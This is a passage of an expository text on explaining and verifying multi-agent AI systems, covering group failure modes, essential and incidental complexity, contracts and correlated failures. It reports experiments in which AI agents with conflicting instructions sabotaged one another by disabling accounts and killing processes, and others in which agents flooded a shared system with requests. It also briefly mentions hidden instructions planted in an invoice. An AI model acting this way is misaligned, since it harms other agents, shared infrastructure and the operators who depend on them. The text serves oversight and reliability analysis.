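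Another experiment kept the arrangement fixed and changed the model. Three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and each started with no information about the others. With every model, the agents soon treated each other as saboteurs and responded with sabotage, such as disabling accounts or repeatedly killing processes. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An investigator therefore needs to know both the arrangement and the model to predict what such a group will do.

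Behaviour that is harmless in one agent can also cause problems when many agents do it. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. One agent doing this alone would have got its job through quickly, but in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

These kinds of failure were already known. Reid and colleagues list six ways in which agents that work well alone can fail as a group, and most resemble failures in the claims system or in Anthropic's experiments.

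| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Other agents pass on and reinforce an error | Both assessors use the misread amount |
| Communication failure | Agents misinterpret or lose information, or talk in circles | The checker and an assessor keep sending a claim back to each other |
| Monoculture collapse | Similar models go wrong in the same situation | Agents in a repeated game all stop cooperating at once |
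| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently | A group votes for the option that the shared facts favour |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or want | Agents with conflicting instructions take one another for saboteurs |
| Mixed motives | Choices that suit each agent leave the group worse off | Agents flood the shared system with requests |

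Adding more models gives little protection if they are similar. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one instance of a model becomes misaligned during a task, others are likely to follow. This risk is relevant to the OpenAI agents of July 2026. Anthropic's agents were also all Claude models with similar instructions, and the company expects behaviour to vary more in real deployments.

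A large population of agents doesn't always behave as a group, though. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where upvotes and comments had no effect on the agents and no consistent leaders emerged. Even if many agents there posted similar messages, that would be weak evidence that they had influenced one another.

Apparent gains from teamwork need the same care. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated agents therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But the independent agents had been told to search the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the coordinated agents found were outside it. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core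 code, the two methods seemed comparable, so much of the apparent advantage came from searching a wider area.

### Roles, norms, incentives and feedback

Much of the vocabulary for explaining whole systems comes from the study of human groups. A role is a stable pattern of work that belongs to one agent or position. A norm is a shared expectation about how to act, usually with some response to violations. An incentive is a gain or loss that the system attaches to an action. Feedback occurs when a system's outputs return to it as inputs.

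These words apply whatever the components are made of, but they can suggest social arrangements that don't exist. For example, telling agents that they have roles doesn't guarantee that they will work differently. Anthropic had swarms of agents build a computer game and tried assigning them to specialised teams or putting one agent in charge as chief executive, but neither made much difference. Anyone who uses such a term in an explanation should therefore say what would happen if the supposed cause were changed.

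| Term | Possible explanation | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | One agent guesses low and another makes up the difference | Swap their personas and see whether the pattern moves with them |
| Norm | Agents leave one another's files alone | Add an agent that edits them and see whether the others respond |
| Incentive | Agents flood the system because extra requests cost them nothing | Charge for each request |
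| Feedback | Payouts rise because each approval raises the next reference | Keep the reference at $1,200 |

The engineer can also use the last test to choose between rival explanations. A claims manager who sees payouts double might reasonably blame rising repair prices. If the engineer fixes the reference at $1,200, every payout will be $1,224 if feedback caused the increase, but payouts will keep rising if repair prices did. The engineer can also rerun the first claim with the approvals stored after round 35. Feedback would then produce a payout of about $2,448 for damage that happened when repairs were cheap.

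The feedback explanation also helps the insurer choose a remedy. Halving each assessor's increase to 1% would only delay the doubling until round 70. Changing one component can fix a behaviour that no component shows alone. Here, if just one assessor repeated the last approval exactly, the system would pay the lower proposal and the rise would stop.

Riedl and Rosas rank claims about emergence by how far the evidence goes: detecting a pattern, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. Charting the rising payouts only detects the drift, whereas fixing the reference tests its cause. They add that a finding depends on the choice of parts, outcome and timescale. An insurer that compared each payout only with the previous one would see a steady 2% rise and might never notice that payouts had doubled.

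Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalate fights between agents because they fail to consider the other agents' goals, but this explanation hasn't yet had such a test. Researchers could tell half the groups of agents at the start that their instructions conflict. If the explanation is right, those groups should reach a truce more often than the rest.

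## Essential and incidental complexity

An explanation of why Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another should mention that their instructions conflicted, but can probably leave out which programming languages the instructions named. Software engineers' distinction between essential and incidental complexity looks well suited to sorting such details. Essential complexity is what any system solving a given problem must have. Incidental complexity comes from how people built a particular system, and they could remove it without changing what the system achieves. Most engineers call it accidental complexity, though they don't mean it arose by mistake.

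### Two ways to draw the line

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) asked whether any single invention could make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Brooks took the terms "essence" and "accident" from Aristotle. The essence of a program is a set of interlocking concepts: its data, the relationships among them, its algorithms and the calls between its functions. Accidents are difficulties that come with producing software but aren't inherent in it, such as having to think about registers and disks. Most observers credited high-level languages, which had already removed many of these difficulties, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Removing the remaining accidents could bring a tenfold gain only if they took up more than nine-tenths of programmers' effort, which Brooks doubted.

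He also counted much arbitrary complexity as essential. Software has to fit the institutions and other systems it deals with. Their interfaces differ mainly because different people designed them, but redesigning the software alone cannot remove those differences.

Moseley and Marks (2006), in *Out of the Tar Pit*, define essential complexity more strictly, as complexity inherent in the problem as the users see it. Complexity is accidental if a team could in principle avoid it and still build a system that users would accept as correct, even if nobody can avoid it in practice. They imagine an ideal world in which speed doesn't matter and a computer can carry out the users' requirements directly. A loop counter can't be essential, because users don't know what one is. The system must keep data that users supply if it may need them again, but a stored copy of anything it could recompute is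 accidental. Moseley and Marks also count control, the order in which things happen, as accidental. They therefore reject Brooks's view that most of the complexity left in software is essential.

The two definitions differ on the insurer's double payment. Because the bank can be slow to confirm a transfer, the control program needs a rule for what to do while it waits. By Brooks's definition, the need for a rule is essential, because the bank's interface forces it on the insurer. By Moseley and Marks's definition, the time limit and the repeated call are accidental, because the users require only that each valid claim gets one payment. *Simplify!* prefers Moseley and Marks's stricter definition but counts mandatory constraints, including legal and technical ones, as part of the problem, so it would class dealing with a slow bank as essential.

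### What a shorter explanation could gain

If an explanation could leave out all incidental complexity, it would be much shorter and still tell readers everything they need. The traces that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines, so there could be a lot to leave out. Programmers already explain a program by its data and operations and rarely mention registers, because compilers are reliable enough that the choice of registers almost never changes the program's result.

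Brooks gives a more general reason why this can work. He says physicists made progress for three centuries with simplified models because the complexities they ignored were not essential to the phenomena. But he warns that a description of software that leaves out its complexity often leaves out its essence too. Anyone shortening an explanation therefore needs a way to tell which complexity is incidental.

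### Taking a part away

One way to test whether a part's complexity is essential is to remove the part, or replace it with something simpler, and see whether the system performs as well. If it does, the difference between the two versions was incidental to whatever the engineer measured. The engineer can run this test without knowing what happens inside the part.

*A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns news stories into podcasts. Its last agent published the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. At first the agent used the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and outside services. It chose tools and filled in their settings inconsistently, and it failed in ways the team couldn't reproduce. Repeated changes to its instructions didn't help.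 The team then gave the agent a single function that published directly, and the step became stable. The system could still publish its podcasts without the protocol, so the protocol was incidental to that task.

A failed removal is harder to interpret, because it shows only that one particular replacement didn't work, and a better one may exist. *Against essential and accidental complexity* makes this a central objection to Brooks. Brooks thought in 1986 that programming languages had already delivered their largest gains, but the essay argues that languages, testing tools and version control have since brought improvements he hadn't imagined. Its author describes writing log-analysis code that a more uniform log format would have made unnecessary. For another task, querying performance data, he estimates that at most 1% of the complexity was essential. Any judgement that something is essential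 is therefore provisional, because someone may later find a way to do without it.

The result of removing a part also depends on which other parts are present. The insurer could still pay claims after removing either assessor, but not after removing both, so neither assessor is essential, but having at least one is. In the version of the claims system used to divide credit, the checker raised accuracy only when there was an assessor. Removal compares two whole systems, so an engineer can't always use the result to label one part essential or incidental.

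Saying that a simpler system does as well as the full one also requires a margin. If each gets 90% right on separate samples of 400 claims, the simpler one could still plausibly be about four points worse. Testing both on the same claims would usually narrow this range.

### Measuring the shortest description

A measure based on description length might not depend on which replacements an engineer happens to try. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin flips almost certainly requires a program about as long as the list itself. By analogy, the essential complexity of a problem could be the length of the shortest program that meets its specification, and any extra length in the actual system would be incidental.

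The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for large objects but can matter a lot for small ones. A greater difficulty is that no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Compressing a file shows that a shorter description exists, but failing to compress it further doesn't prove that the description is the shortest possible. Similarly, an engineer who fails to remove some complexity hasn't proved that it is essential. ACCU's *Reasoning about Complexity* estimates a solution's complexity by adding up the nodes and links in a graph, and says that no good measure of accidental complexity exists yet.

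Kolmogorov complexity also counts noise. Suppose the insurer's log records which assessor finished first on each of 1,000 claims, and the order is as random as a coin flip. An exact description takes about 1,000 bits, yet hardly any reader would want those bits. In 1996 Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a measure that separates regularities from noise. Their effective complexity is the length of a short description of the regularities alone, and

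total information = effective complexity + entropy

where entropy measures the remaining randomness. For the assessors, the regularity is that each is equally likely to finish first, which takes a few words to state. The other 1,000 bits or so are entropy. This is close to what a good explanation does, since it keeps the pattern and drops the individual coin flips.

However, somebody has to decide which patterns count as regularities. Choosing the patterns that make the total description shortest can give an overseer a bad answer. Suppose the log also records how long the bank took to confirm each payment and how many transfers the system sent. One way to describe the transfers is "one per claim, with these exceptions". Another is to use perhaps 200 bits to state the rule that a confirmation taking more than thirty seconds leads to a second transfer.

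| Claims paid twice, out of 1,000 | Bits to list the exceptions | Bits to state the rule | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | List |
| 10 | 78 | 200 | List |
| 100 | 464 | 200 | Rule |

If the record contains only one double payment, or even ten, the shortest description treats them as noise. The overseer would much rather have the rule behind them, because the system could pay every claim twice on a day when the bank is slow. Description length weights a rule by how much of the record it accounts for, and the record may contain little sign of the harm the rule could do. A short description can also be hard to use. For example, the rules of the Game of Life are short, but it is hard to predict the R pentomino from them.

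### One agent in place of several

For composed AI systems, researchers have mostly relied on removal and substitution, and they most often test the use of several agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) studied workflows whose agents all use the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the sequence. They asked whether one agent could play all the roles in turn. This agent keeps a single conversation, and at each step the control program adds the next role's instructions to the end. The model can then reuse its stored calculations for the earlier text instead of processing it again.

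The study proves that this gives the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents under three conditions. The tools must have the same effects whenever they receive the same inputs. The choice of the next step must depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs. The model must choose its words by a fixed rule or with the same random numbers in both versions. The proof is by induction. At every step, both versions give the same model the same instructions and history, so they produce the same next message, and therefore the same transcript.

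In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini ran workflows designed by two search programs. AFlow came from earlier work, and the team built OneFlow to favour fewer agents with longer instructions. The averages below give equal weight to six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering. One of the six, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining several facts.

| Method | Average score | HotpotQA |
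|---|---|---|
| One call, with step-by-step reasoning | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| AFlow, separate agents | 78.9 | 72.1 |
| AFlow, one agent | 77.7 | 68.4 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| OneFlow, one agent | 79.4 | 73.5 |

Merging the agents changed the average score by about a point or less. It reduced the estimated cost across the six benchmarks by 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow, assuming ideal reuse of the stored calculations. Xu and colleagues conclude that one agent performs as well as several or slightly better. This slightly overstates the result for AFlow, which lost 3.7 points on HotpotQA, where its scores varied by only about 0.2 between runs.

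The single agent still followed all the workflow's steps and instructions. A single call without those steps scored two to four points lower. An explanation of one of these systems can therefore often leave out the number of agents, but it has to say that the model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it.

This simplification is likely to fail when the conditions of the proof don't hold. A bank that sometimes confirms in two seconds and sometimes in forty breaks the condition on tools. Anthropic's four voting agents each had facts that the others lacked, so they didn't share one history. One agent also can't play the roles of different models. In a small trial, a workflow that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on the reading benchmark DROP. That beat every workflow using only GPT-4o mini, but OneFlow with Haiku alone scored 87.5.

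Fu and colleagues tested a larger change, replacing whole multi-agent arrangements with a single agent that doesn't necessarily follow the same steps. Five of the six arrangements did worse overall than the single agent. The sixth, EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it works, scored about three points higher than the single agent in each of three runs but used 1.27 times as many tokens. About two-thirds of its net gain came from one collection of reasoning problems, and it did worse than the single agent on competition mathematics. Fu and colleagues say only further experiments could show whether the gain came from having several agents or from the revised instructions or extra calls.

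Other arrangements helped on particular tasks. Debate between agents raised the score on one coding benchmark from 85% to 95%. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching for information and inspecting files, an arrangement called Jarvis solved 47% with GPT-4.1, compared with 38% for the single agent. Jarvis also used 28% fewer tokens. This was a single run, so part of the gap could be chance. With Qwen3-32B, Jarvis solved 26% and the single agent solved 31%.

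Whether it is worth using several agents therefore depends on the task and the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares ways of coordinating agents across interactive tasks and several families of models. According to Fu and colleagues, the paper argues that several agents bring a net gain only when the benefit of coordination exceeds the overhead of communication. The models in the experiments above are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may need less help from a workflow or make better use of other agents.

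### Incidental to which requirement?

Whether a part is essential or incidental can depend on the requirement. *How does software development relate to reality?* (2020) retells a story from the software consultant Dan North about a project whose users insisted on a way to print their data. They were putting the printout next to their computers and typing the figures into a second system. Once they learned the data could go there directly, printing was no longer essential. The article concludes that there may be no essential complexity at all.

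The insurer has a similar problem with its second assessor. The assessor is incidental if the requirement is to pay the right sum and one assessor is as accurate as two, but the same software is essential if the insurer has promised its regulator two independent assessments. But the article's conclusion goes further than an explanation requires. Once someone has fixed the requirement, the removal test can give a definite answer, and the explanation can state both, for example by saying "the second assessor doesn't improve accuracy" instead of "the second assessor doesn't matter".

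Accuracy is also a narrow requirement, because systems with equal accuracy can carry very different risks. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the debate arrangement and ChatEval had almost the same overall accuracy, 74.7% and 74.9%. But debate scored 28% on competition mathematics and 53% on following instructions, while ChatEval scored 4% and 85%. Replacing one with the other would hardly change overall accuracy but would change which users got wrong answers.

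Errors can also differ in size. Suppose two versions of the claims system each get 980 of 1,000 payouts right. In one version, all 20 errors are overpayments of $50, for a total loss of $1,000. In the other, 18 are overpayments of $50 and two are overpayments of $40,000, for a total loss of $80,900. Both versions are 98% accurate, so an engineer who compared only accuracy would call the difference between them incidental.

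Merging agents can create a risk of this sort. Xu and colleagues used a single conversation in which each role can read what the earlier roles wrote, and they think this extra context explains why OneFlow did slightly better with one agent. In the claims system, though, assessor B would read A's proposal before making its own, so the insurer would lose whatever protection came from separate judgements. An instruction to the model hidden in an invoice would also stay in the conversation for every later role, whereas the original reader passes on only a few fields. The benchmark scores measure neither risk.

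### Parts that nobody designed

Moseley and Marks define essential complexity as the complexity inherent in the users' problem. They assume that users understand that problem, though they admit this may be optimistic. For a trained network, often nobody can state the problem fully. The insurer uses a model to read handwriting partly because no one can write down rules for recognising every 4. So there is no written specification to compare the network with, and engineers did not design individual weights to do particular jobs.

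*On the Relationship of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Essential Complexity* (Barz-Cech, 2025) uses the term differently, for complexity that arises from undiscovered aspects of the problem. Barz-Cech recommends explaining a model after the fact if people can easily verify the explanation, and using a simpler surrogate model if they can't. The choice then depends on how hard it would be to find out that an explanation is wrong, which people can at least investigate, rather than on what a designer intended.

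Testing whether a part is essential by removing it doesn't depend on a designer's intentions either, though it does require a task and a score. After Sutter and colleagues removed the supposed carrying feature from Llama 3.1 8B, the model could still add almost as well, so the feature was close to incidental for that task.

A general model can do many things that its task doesn't require. For a model that assesses insurance claims, the ability to write code is incidental, and payouts would probably stay the same if the insurer could remove it. But an auditor still needs to know about that ability to work out what the model could do if a claimant hid instructions in a form. The auditor would have to test this with inputs that ordinary claims don't contain.

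### When incidental details cause failures

The strongest reason to include incidental detail is that it often causes failures. Moseley and Marks consider stored state, meaning data that a program keeps and can change, the largest remaining cause of complexity in most large systems, and they believe the vast majority of this state is accidental. They argue that testing a system in one state doesn't establish how it will behave in another. They also note that if a procedure with no state of its own calls one that depends on stored data, nobody can understand the first without considering that data.

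Their advice is for builders, who can remove accidental state from the system. A cache left out of an explanation is still in the system and can still return an outdated value. A package cache, a local store of downloaded software, played a similar part in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

The last step of Bandara and colleagues' podcast system kept failing before the team replaced the protocol. A short account of that step might have read "the agent publishes the script on GitHub", which describes what any version of the system has to do but doesn't explain the failures. Similarly, describing the insurer's system as "it pays the approved sum" wouldn't explain why a claim was paid twice.

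A short explanation can leave out such details at first, and people can add them after something fails. This works reasonably well if the trace still contains the details and the failure is easy to reverse. It works badly for the insurer, which may not recover money it has already sent, and it doesn't help an overseer who is trying to prevent the first failure. But including every incidental detail would mean handing over the whole trace and all the code, and the reader would be unlikely to find the thirty-second rule in them.

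### Details that an explanation may omit

Whether a detail is essential to the system is a separate question from whether an explanation needs it. The table compares four details of the claims system, using Moseley and Marks's definition of "essential" and assuming the requirement is that the system pays the right sum once.

| Detail | Essential to the system? | Why did it pay $3,900? | Why did a second assessment not help? | Why did it pay another claim twice? |
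|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $250 deductible | Yes | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Both assessors use the same amount field | No | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The payment call repeats after thirty seconds | No | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| The format of times in the log | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The deductible is essential to paying claims correctly but irrelevant to the double payment. An explanation of the double payment has to include the repeated call, even though that call is incidental. An explanation can therefore omit any detail, essential or incidental, if changing it would not change the answer to the reader's question in any situation the reader cares about.

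A manager forecasting next month's ordinary payouts can ignore many details, including the number of agents and most of what happens inside them. A developer who wants a cheaper system can ignore parts that can be removed without changing the relevant scores and risks. An auditor can ignore parts that only save time or money, but has to know which components share a model or an input, even if that sharing has never affected a payout. An investigator who doesn't yet know why a run failed shouldn't exclude anything just because it looks incidental. They can drop a detail from the explanation once a replay without it, or with a different value for it, fails in the same way.

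Often the best way to shorten an explanation is to turn an incidental detail into a condition. For the claims system, the explanation could be "for burst-pipe claims under $20,000, the payout is usually the recorded damage minus the deductible, and the system sends it once if the bank confirms within thirty seconds". The condition about the bank leaves out the control program, the payment tool and the repeated call, but an overseer who reads it would still know to check for double payments when the bank is slow.

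## When explanations of the parts can be combined

Aggregation means combining explanations of parts into one explanation of a larger part or of the whole system. For example, "the system pays the recorded damage minus the deductible, once, if the bank confirms in time" combines facts about the assessors, the payment tool and the bank. The combined explanation can be wrong even if the explanation of each part is right.

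For an exact definition, it helps to treat each component's explanation as a rule that predicts the component's output from its inputs. An investigator combines the rules by following the wiring. Each predicted output becomes an input to the rules for the components that receive it, until only the final result is left. The combination succeeds for a stated set of changes if, for every change in the set,

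result predicted by the combined rules = result from the real system

This is the test for causal abstraction again, applied to a simple model built from explanations of the parts. In the burst-pipe claim, those explanations are that the reader wrote 4,150 in the amount field, each assessor subtracts the deductible from that field, and the checker approves matching proposals. Together they predict a payout of $3,900, or $1,200 if someone corrects the field.

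Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for neural networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, building on a framework by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. Someone must be able to rebuild each component's function from its explanation, to within a chosen error. If every component can be rebuilt with no error, connecting the rebuilt components reproduces the behaviour of the whole. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues also warn that an investigator who divides a model in the wrong places can end up with descriptions that are "locally correct while remaining globally uninformative". For example, an insurer that grouped its components by supplier could describe every group correctly and still not show how an amount travels from the invoice to the bank.

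Small errors in the explanations of the parts can cause a large error in the combined explanation. Suppose an explanation of the assessors is never off by more than $10, and the control program refers proposals above $5,000 to a person. If the explanation predicts $4,995 and the assessors propose $5,003, the combined explanation predicts an immediate payment, but the claim is actually referred to a person. An investigator should look for thresholds like this before relying on a tolerance for each part.

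### Five conditions

The conditions for aggregation become clear when an engineer tries to join two accounts, such as those of the reader and the assessors.

Explanations of different parts need a shared vocabulary before they can be combined. If "amount" includes tax in one explanation but not in the other, the combination can be wrong even when both are correct. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report a similar mismatch in their own software, which checks agents against rules. One piece of code used a single name to record whether an output contained personal information, while another stored the same fact inside a nested structure. A rule that used the single name worked when the software enforced it but came out false, without warning, when the software measured compliance, so the same rule had two compliance rates.

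Even "because" can have two meanings. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes explanations that give enough causes to reproduce a failure from those that show how to avoid it, and notes that neither kind can be deduced from the other. Suppose the control program also refers every claim on a policy less than a month old, and a claim for $8,000 on a two-week-old policy goes to a person. The amount is enough to explain the referral, but a smaller claim would also have been referred because the policy is new. If one component's explanation uses "because" in the first sense and the next component's uses it in the second, combining them can lead to a false prediction.

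The interfaces also have to match, so that what one part's explanation assumes follows from what the previous part's explanation guarantees. The assessors may propose the correct payout whenever the amount they receive is right, but the reader may be guaranteed only to output a positive number in dollars. The formats are compatible and the software runs without errors, but that doesn't guarantee that the two together propose the correct payout, and in the burst-pipe claim they didn't.

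At least one of the explanations needs to cover each channel between the parts. The doubling payouts, for example, could not be explained without the store of past approvals. Ordinary messages are also easy to overlook. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coordinated selection of facts can lead an agent to a false belief even when no single message is openly malicious. An investigator who recorded only the instructions that agents gave each other would miss this.

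To say how often a combined explanation is right, the investigator also has to know whether errors tend to occur in the same cases. Suppose each of two assessors misjudges 10% of claims. Both will misjudge about 1% of claims if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they always go wrong together, in which case the second assessment gives no protection.

Finally, each account has to be valid for the inputs its part actually receives. In the earlier test, which had equal numbers of printed and handwritten invoices, the reader was right 95% of the time. If the insurer then sends printed invoices to cheaper software, the unchanged reader will get only handwritten ones and be right about 91% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues guard against misapplying reliability figures by giving each one a scope, consisting of the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents. They make no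 claims outside that scope.

### Contracts

Software engineers have long used contracts to check that interfaces match. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the contract for an agent that issues refunds assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent will stay within the authorised limit. A component satisfies its contract if it meets the guarantee in every possible run where the assumption holds, so it can't violate the contract in a run where the assumption is false.

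Assume-guarantee reasoning derives a contract for a pair of components from their separate contracts:

1. If A₁ holds, the reader ensures G₁.
2. If A₂ holds, the assessors ensure G₂.
3. G₁ implies A₂.
4. Therefore, if A₁ holds, the pair ensures G₂.

Let A₁ be the statement that the invoice is printed and in dollars, and G₁ the statement that the amount field equals the invoice total. A₂ is the same as G₁, and G₂ is the statement that both proposals equal the amount field minus the deductible. For brevity, the example assumes that the retriever finds the right clauses. It follows that, for printed invoices in dollars, both proposals equal the invoice total minus the deductible. This conclusion doesn't require testing the pair together, which matters a great deal in a system with many components.

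In the burst-pipe claim, the plumber wrote the invoice by hand, so A₁ was false and neither the reader nor the assessors broke a contract. The insurer had accepted an invoice that no contract covered, so an auditor could ask who was responsible for keeping such invoices out or for getting a reader that could handle them.

For two agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues add requirements beyond matching formats and assumptions. One agent's rules must not allow an action that the other's rules forbid. If an agent makes a mistake and recovers, the state it leaves must still satisfy the next agent's assumptions. For example, a reader might write "unknown" in the amount field when an invoice is illegible, but this helps only if the assessors can handle that value.

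*Agent Contracts* (2026) uses "contract" in a different sense, to mean a limit on the resources an agent may use, together with criteria for success.

### Loops

Assume-guarantee reasoning is straightforward when information flows in one direction. In a loop, each component's assumption may depend on the other's guarantee. Suppose the assessors propose fair payouts if the stored approvals are fair, and the stored approvals are fair if the assessors' proposals are. Both statements can be true even if every payout is unfair.

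The usual solution is to reason forward in time, as in a rule that the computer scientists Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published in 1981. If the store starts with fair approvals, and each round's proposals are fair whenever all earlier approvals were, then the payouts are fair in every round. This kind of argument can rule out bad outcomes, but it can't guarantee that a good one will eventually happen. For example, if the checker and an assessor each wait to hear from the other before answering, the claim stays pending forever even though both keep their contracts.

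Tolerances also accumulate in a loop. The assessors in the rising-payout example may propose up to 5% more than the last approval, so after n rounds their contract guarantees only that

payout ≤ original payout × 1.05ⁿ

After 35 rounds, the limit is about 5.5 times the original payout. Damage that first cost the insurer $1,200 could cost it about $6,600 without any breach of the contract. The limit wouldn't grow this way if the contract tied proposals to a list of current repair prices.

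Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only graphs without loops. To apply their results to the claims system, an engineer would have to limit how many times the checker can return a claim and then treat each round as a separate set of components.

### Why guarantees about learned models are statistical

Contracts can support a proof if someone can prove that each component satisfies its contract, but this is rarely possible for learned models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers traditionally justify confidence in a critical system by understanding almost completely how it works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning systems because training produces millions or billions of weights that happen to work on the examples, without reasons that anyone can check.

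Testing can't easily make up for this. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Aircraft makers aim for a critical failure rate no worse than one in a billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years to support by testing alone. They need far less testing because they understand their designs. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no relevant faults, n hours without failure suggest that it will probably run for another 10n. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply to systems with learned components.

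A language model can produce different plans from the same instruction, so Bensalem and colleagues use contracts that hold with some probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues do too, and they distinguish hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly. To satisfy its contract, an agent must have at least a stated probability of breaking no hard rule during a session, and at least the same probability of recovering from any serious lapse in following its soft rules within a set number of steps.

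### From five accounts to fifty

Once guarantees or explanations come with percentages, combining them requires some arithmetic. Suppose an investigator has accounts of five components, each right in 98% of cases. Each account is wrong in 2% of cases, so at least one is wrong in no more than 5 × 2% = 10%. All five are therefore right in at least 90% of cases, whatever the relationship between their errors. In general, for m accounts with accuracies p₁ to pₘ,

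P(all right) ≥ max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

The probability that the explanations of the parts are all correct is at most the accuracy of the least accurate one. If their errors are independent, this probability is the product of their accuracies.

| Accounts, each 98% right | All right, at least | All right, if errors are independent | All right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 90.4% | 98% |
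| 10 | 80% | 81.7% | 98% |
| 20 | 60% | 66.8% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 36.4% | 98% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues note that both limits can be reached, so nobody can tighten them without more information. Fifty accounts reach the lower limit if each is wrong in a different 2% of cases, because every case then has exactly one wrong account. They reach the upper limit if all fifty are wrong in the same 2%.

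The accuracy of an account is usually an estimate. If an engineer tests an account on 200 cases and finds 4 errors, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 95%, and five accounts with that accuracy are guaranteed to all be right in only 75% of cases. To guarantee that fifty accounts are all right in 90% of cases, each would have to be right in 99.8%. To establish that for one account with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to test it on about 1,500 cases and find no errors.

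A combined explanation can still be right when some of the accounts are wrong, for example if the checker's account is wrong about a claim that the checker would have approved anyway. A run may also use only a few of a system's components. If each run uses five out of fifty, and each account is right on 98% of the runs that use its component, the lower limit for a run is again 90%.

Bensalem and colleagues apply the same lower limit to three checks on a care robot, covering its plan, its surroundings and its movements. They also give an exact formula, which multiplies the probability that the first check holds by the probability that the second holds given the first, and by the probability that the third holds given the other two. The formula doesn't assume that the checks are independent, but it requires measuring those conditional probabilities.

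Another of their formulas raises the lower limit by adding, for each pair of checks, the chance that both fail. The result can be too high when all three checks can fail at once. If all three fail together in 10% of runs and otherwise always hold, the formula gives a lower limit of 100% for the share of runs in which the robot is safe, but the true figure is 90%.

### Agents that fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how strongly the failures of two agents are related. Their main experiment used 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent passed its work to another, and ordinary code scored each agent separately. In 6,000 of them, both agents ran on the same small model from Mistral.

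| Result, both agents on the same model | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 38% | 60% |
| Both fail | 15% | 36% |

When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time. This overlap helps if the system needs both agents to succeed, because the failures affect fewer tasks, but it hurts if the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes.

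Using a model from another company for the second agent reduced that figure to 79%, which is still far from independence, presumably because some tasks are hard for every model. Choosing a different model helped consistently, but whether it came from the same company made no reliable difference. The pattern also appeared when the agents never saw each other's output, so errors passed on from the first agent can't be the whole explanation. These were small models that failed on more than a third of the tasks, and the figures may be quite different for stronger ones.

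These results are about the failures of agents, but the same arithmetic applies to errors in explanations of agents. If one language model explains all five components of a system, its mistakes may well coincide too.

Knowing how often each pair of components is right together doesn't tell us how often all of them are. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example of three components, each right 60% of the time, where each pair is right together 46.5% of the time. All three could be right together between 33.0% and 46.5% of the time. Assuming a standard statistical form for the dependence gives a single figure of 39.2%, but in the worst case that figure is wrong, and collecting more data only makes people more confident in it.

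Running the whole system is the most direct remedy. In one experiment with four agents on the same model, all four succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. Results for single agents and pairs let Bhardwaj and colleagues certify only that the figure was at least 25%, and adding results for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41%. An investigator can likewise test a combined explanation by comparing its predictions with runs of the whole system, instead of relying on the accuracy of the explanation's parts.

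### Reconciling conflicting explanations

Zhu and colleagues described three obstacles to combining explanations, each involving a failure of at least one of the five conditions. First, pixel maps, word weights and action logs are not expressed in common terms. Second, an error that appears several steps later has passed through channels that an explanation of one step doesn't cover. Third, when many users' runs overlap, an investigator may not know which inputs a component received for the request that failed.

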